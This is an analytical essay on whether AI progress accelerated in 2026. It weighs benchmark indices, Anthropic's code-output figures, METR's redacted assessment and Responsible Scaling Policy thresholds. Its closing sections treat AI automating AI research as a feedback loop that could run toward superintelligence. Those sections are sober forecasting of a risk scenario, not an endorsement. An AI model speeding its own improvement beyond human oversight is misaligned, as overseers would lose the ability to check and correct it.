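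By the logistic formula, a rise from 1% to 70.3% takes 26 index points if ARC-AGI-3 is as steep as the original ARC-AGI. That would be well over a year's progress in eight months. If its slope is 0.5, the rise takes 11 points, about the same as the ordinary trend over that time. In March, nobody could have estimated the slope from the leading models' scores, because those scores were all close to zero.

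Scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 percentage points more than with the standard one. Designers of new tests look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so a low first score partly reflects how they chose the tasks, and it gives developers a well-known weakness to work on.

The improvement is still real, because GPT-6.2 Astra can do something that no model could do in March. But it met none of Epoch AI's employee standards when it attempted the organisation's own work, so its progress on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over to everything else. A capability index is better suited than any single benchmark to detecting a general jump.

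### A step or a change in slope?

Scores from later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time step or the start of faster progress. If it was a step of 5.8 points and the old rate of 13.6 points a year then resumed, new models in October 2026 would still score about six points above the old trend line. If the rate instead doubled after the April step, they would score about 13 points above it. That seven-point gap should be visible even with a handful of models.

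The evidence from public models seems to support a step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), accepts that one can argue from these models that there was a step at Mythos Preview and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. This concession carries more weight because Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading.

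The most natural reading of the public scores is therefore that capability made a level jump in spring 2026, but this is not certain. The apparent jump equaled about five months of progress. The evidence for it comes from one model and one company's mostly internal tests, and the only independent measurement was too imprecise to check it. The public evidence for a change in slope is stronger for 2024, when two partly overlapping measures began rising nearly twice as fast, than for 2026.

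Public scores also leave out unreleased models. METR estimates that, with Anthropic's unreleased models included, progress on the company's index has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The step at Mythos Preview may have been the first public sign of this faster progress.

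## What records from inside AI companies show

Productivity gains are most likely to turn into a jump in capability when the work is AI research. When AI researchers work faster, they produce better models sooner, and those models can speed up the next round of research. An accountant who works twice as fast with AI gets more accounts done but doesn't improve the AI.

Faster researchers don't guarantee this, however. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new model, and each model makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast as before. If each model also takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If the easy improvements run out and each model instead takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months.

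We therefore need to know how much AI speeds up researchers, and how much sooner better models arrive as a result. AI companies hold most of the relevant records and rarely share them, but Anthropic published several sets in 2026.

### How much code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Infobae (2026) later reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that the share passed 90% in September.

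Anthropic also counts the lines of code that each engineer merges per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose:

| Period | Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 45 times |

The last figure comes from the securities filing, which may define contributions differently. If the definition is the same, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, after growing by less than 50% in the quarter before. Engineers may have started running many agents at once, or the agents may have written much longer code, but a count of lines doesn't show which.

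Anthropic says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone for four years to make them, so they didn't save it four years of salary.

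In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain by comparing two options. Anthropic would have to be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up in exchange for every employee working four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company had gained that much.

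### OpenAI's public code

Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's work because the company publishes the code of its coding agent, Codex. Epoch AI analysed pull requests by 41 core contributors. It had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

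| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third of 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| First of 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second of 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a working day, so the last column is a sign of AI's help, provided the estimates are right. The share rose roughly eightfold between late 2025 and spring 2026, at about the same time as Anthropic's code output began to rise sharply. The first row is less informative because its 2.0% represents only two days.

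The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but their estimates of the hours differed. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, which is enough to move many days across the 24-hour threshold. Epoch AI also had to infer working days from when contributors saved their changes. If someone worked on a feature for a week and saved it all on Friday, the whole week's work would count as Friday's.

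Even if the estimates were perfect, a rise in this repository wouldn't show that OpenAI's research has sped up. The data concern engineering, and building a coding agent's software is a different job from deciding how to train the model inside it.

### From lines of code to research

Kwa has tried to work out how much eight times as much code adds to a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which researchers keep dividing their time as before. If they spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code, their output rises by

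**8^0.5 = 2.83 times**

This estimate assumes that AI speeds up only coding. It also depends on the share of time spent on coding, which Kwa considers quite uncertain. The uplift is 1.9 times if that share was 30% and 4.3 times if it was 70%.

The result depends little on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. If the two are complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding far more productive. That speedup frees many hours for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

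| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The second and third columns are for an eightfold increase in code output. The estimates in the fourth column agree closely only by coincidence, because σ matters least when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. The last column applies the same equations to the third-quarter figure. That larger code count makes the estimate less precise, with a range from under four to over twelve.

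Kwa then considers why the new lines may be worth less than the old ones.

**AI may speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code.** If the difference is large, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

**Code written with AI may use more lines to do the same thing.** In METR's first trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI. They wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing by 1.83 to adjust for this reduces the increase from 8 times as much code to 4.4 times as much. If we also use the lower speedup for high-stakes code, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

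**Some code is barely useful.** Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. Such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If half the lines at Anthropic are like this, and each is worth 10% as much as an ordinary line, then eight times the code is worth 4.4 times as much, for an uplift of 2.1. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the uplift is about 1.5. These estimates are probably too low, because Kwa's formula already assumes that extra code is worth less than the first lines.

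These corrections all lower the estimate, but AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, though some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Wordiness alone can't easily explain the growth from 2.5 to 8 times the earlier output. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when that growth began, and newer models don't seem much wordier to Kwa.

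### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress as much

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If they think of experiments three times as fast but have the same number of chips, many of the experiments will have to wait. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

**speed of progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45**

With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold labour uplift would make progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). To double the speed of progress, AI would have to raise researchers' output about 3.5-fold.

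The formula implies that a fourfold uplift, as reported in the staff poll, would have made progress 2.1 times as fast. But Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview put AI's contribution "well short of" a doubling. If the exponents are about right, the staff overestimated their gains, as Anthropic suspected.

The exponents are uncertain. They describe how the inputs combine at one moment and don't account for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Overall progress can still be fast when the gain from AI is modest, because Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. By the formula, that growth alone makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year.

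### How much research Claude leads

Counting code leaves out the work of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure of the share of the company's research and development that AI performs.

The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale that Epoch AI proposed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

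IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. By the definitions used for other kinds of work, roughly a quarter was automation and most of the rest was augmentation.

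Claude models did the work, investigated it and rated it, so a consistent error in how they judge their own role would affect the total. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude took over a quarter of the work but people spent as long supervising that work as they once spent doing it, research would be no faster.

We would also like to know whether Claude leads the decisions that matter most. *When AI builds itself* describes three tests of this:

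- Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000.
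- Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

In the first two tests, people chose the goal and a way to measure success. The agents' solution in the second didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The third test comes closest to measuring research judgement, but it compares models with people at moments when they were known to have chosen badly, so it can show that newer models do better than older ones but not that models choose better than researchers. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

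These results fit Epoch AI's finding that agents failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Models had become very good at pursuing a fixed target and were improving at choosing the next step, but they still had trouble when the target was unclear.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed records of test scores, computing power used for training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

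*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers. METR could disclose that these redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. Outsiders therefore know how much of the argument is missing but can't check the missing parts.

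METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The part that METR could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the capability index, with unreleased models included:

| Calculation | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
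|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row is a serious qualification. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise only makes up for that, and the acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would leave room for the higher figure.

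The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR itself raised this possibility. The company's records therefore have the same weakness as the public indices.

#### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the results from public models alone. METR's data make that explanation harder to support, because the unreleased models that came later also lie well above the old trend line.

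But the step may still account for part of the rise to 1.9 times the old rate. Anthropic's old trend rose 13.6 points a year, so progress at 1.9 times that rate adds about 12 more points a year. Mythos Preview's step of 5.8 points is nearly half of that. Without it, progress over the year is still about 1.5 times the old rate. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, and reached a similar result. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points well.

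Both calculations are rough, and the comment is an informal exercise. The calculations suggest both a one-time jump and a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A few more models should make this clearer.

#### How much of it comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic's progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of 1.9 times.

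METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted, but the timing offers a partial check. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and the code figures fit this. Before any corrections, Kwa's method implies that 2.5 times as much code made progress about 1.3 times as fast at the end of 2025, and it gives 1.8 times for the second quarter of 2026. It therefore seems that AI's help was too small at first to explain a doubling in the pace of progress, but grew enough within six months to explain most of one.

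New training methods or better data that arrived over the same months, rather than AI, could have caused the acceleration. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping people and by doing work they supervised.

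The estimates have also risen with newer models. Mowshowitz lists a figure of at least 1.5 from one Anthropic system card in autumn 2026, then about 1.7 from another, then 1.9 from METR. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it has set for itself, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

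1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research and development, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

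Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even so, the public report would have given readers a different impression from the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and says the public report understated the acceleration.

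METR had also criticised the February 2026 risk report. It accepted the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It faulted Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

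In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, believes Anthropic has already met it.

The wording of the conditions supports her reading. They depend on what Anthropic observes or expects, and they require only that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI, not proof that AI alone has doubled the rate. On METR's figures, the second condition is met, but the first is too close to call because the main estimate is 1.9 and the overall judgement is about two. If the estimate of 1.4 is more accurate, Anthropic is still well short of a doubling.

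### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Capability grows because companies train with more computing power and find algorithms that use it more efficiently. If each contributes half of the growth and only the algorithms improve faster, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

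Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes a ninefold labour uplift (3²). The table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming that AI causes all the acceleration.

| Share of growth that comes from algorithms | Labour uplift if progress is 2 times as fast | Labour uplift if progress is 1.4 times as fast |
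|---|---|---|
| One half | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Two thirds | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Four fifths | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Cotra's own range is a four- to ninefold uplift. She raises it to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace takes more and more labour. She notes that Anthropic staff now informally report a 12-fold uplift from internal models. She describes a tenfold uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

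Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's of ten conflict less than they appear to. Kwa's covers only help with code in the second quarter, while Cotra's is for the autumn. But Cotra infers her figure from the pace of progress, so it is only as reliable as METR's estimate of that pace and the attribution of the faster progress to AI. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, her method gives roughly Kwa's estimate.

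Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, a figure he said people often overestimate (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Both statements fit METR's conclusion that training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Kaplan's statement also favours the lower rows of the table, where doubling the pace takes a smaller labour uplift.

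Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a company trains each released model cheaply, it may still need an enormous number of chips for the experiments that make this possible.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is a useful check on capability scores because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers can tune a model to benchmarks, but it also doesn't capture any real ability that stage adds. According to 机器之心, the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

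### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

If AI has sped up research and better AI speeds it up further, progress could become extremely fast. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating the trend leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research fully, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power.

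Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, more capable models provide more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful labour.

Next, the extra labour has to increase total research effort even if computing power doesn't grow any faster than before. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power to prevent this almost entirely. A doubling of progress that came mostly from labour would rule out that view, but a shortage could still begin to matter later, when researchers have far more ideas than they can test. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

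Finally, the extra effort has to produce better models. This stage determines whether the example company's development times shrink or grow, because it accounts for how much harder each improvement is than the last. Davidson sees only slightly stronger evidence here. Progress was easier than he had expected, partly because of reinforcement learning, but gains from a new method can come quickly at first and much more slowly later.

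He concludes that a runaway acceleration is more likely than before, but he is still unsure whether it will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast and keep it at that pace.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to well-specified tasks.

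The argument that organisations are slow to adopt AI applies least to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research before anyone outside has seen it. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to delay the next model.
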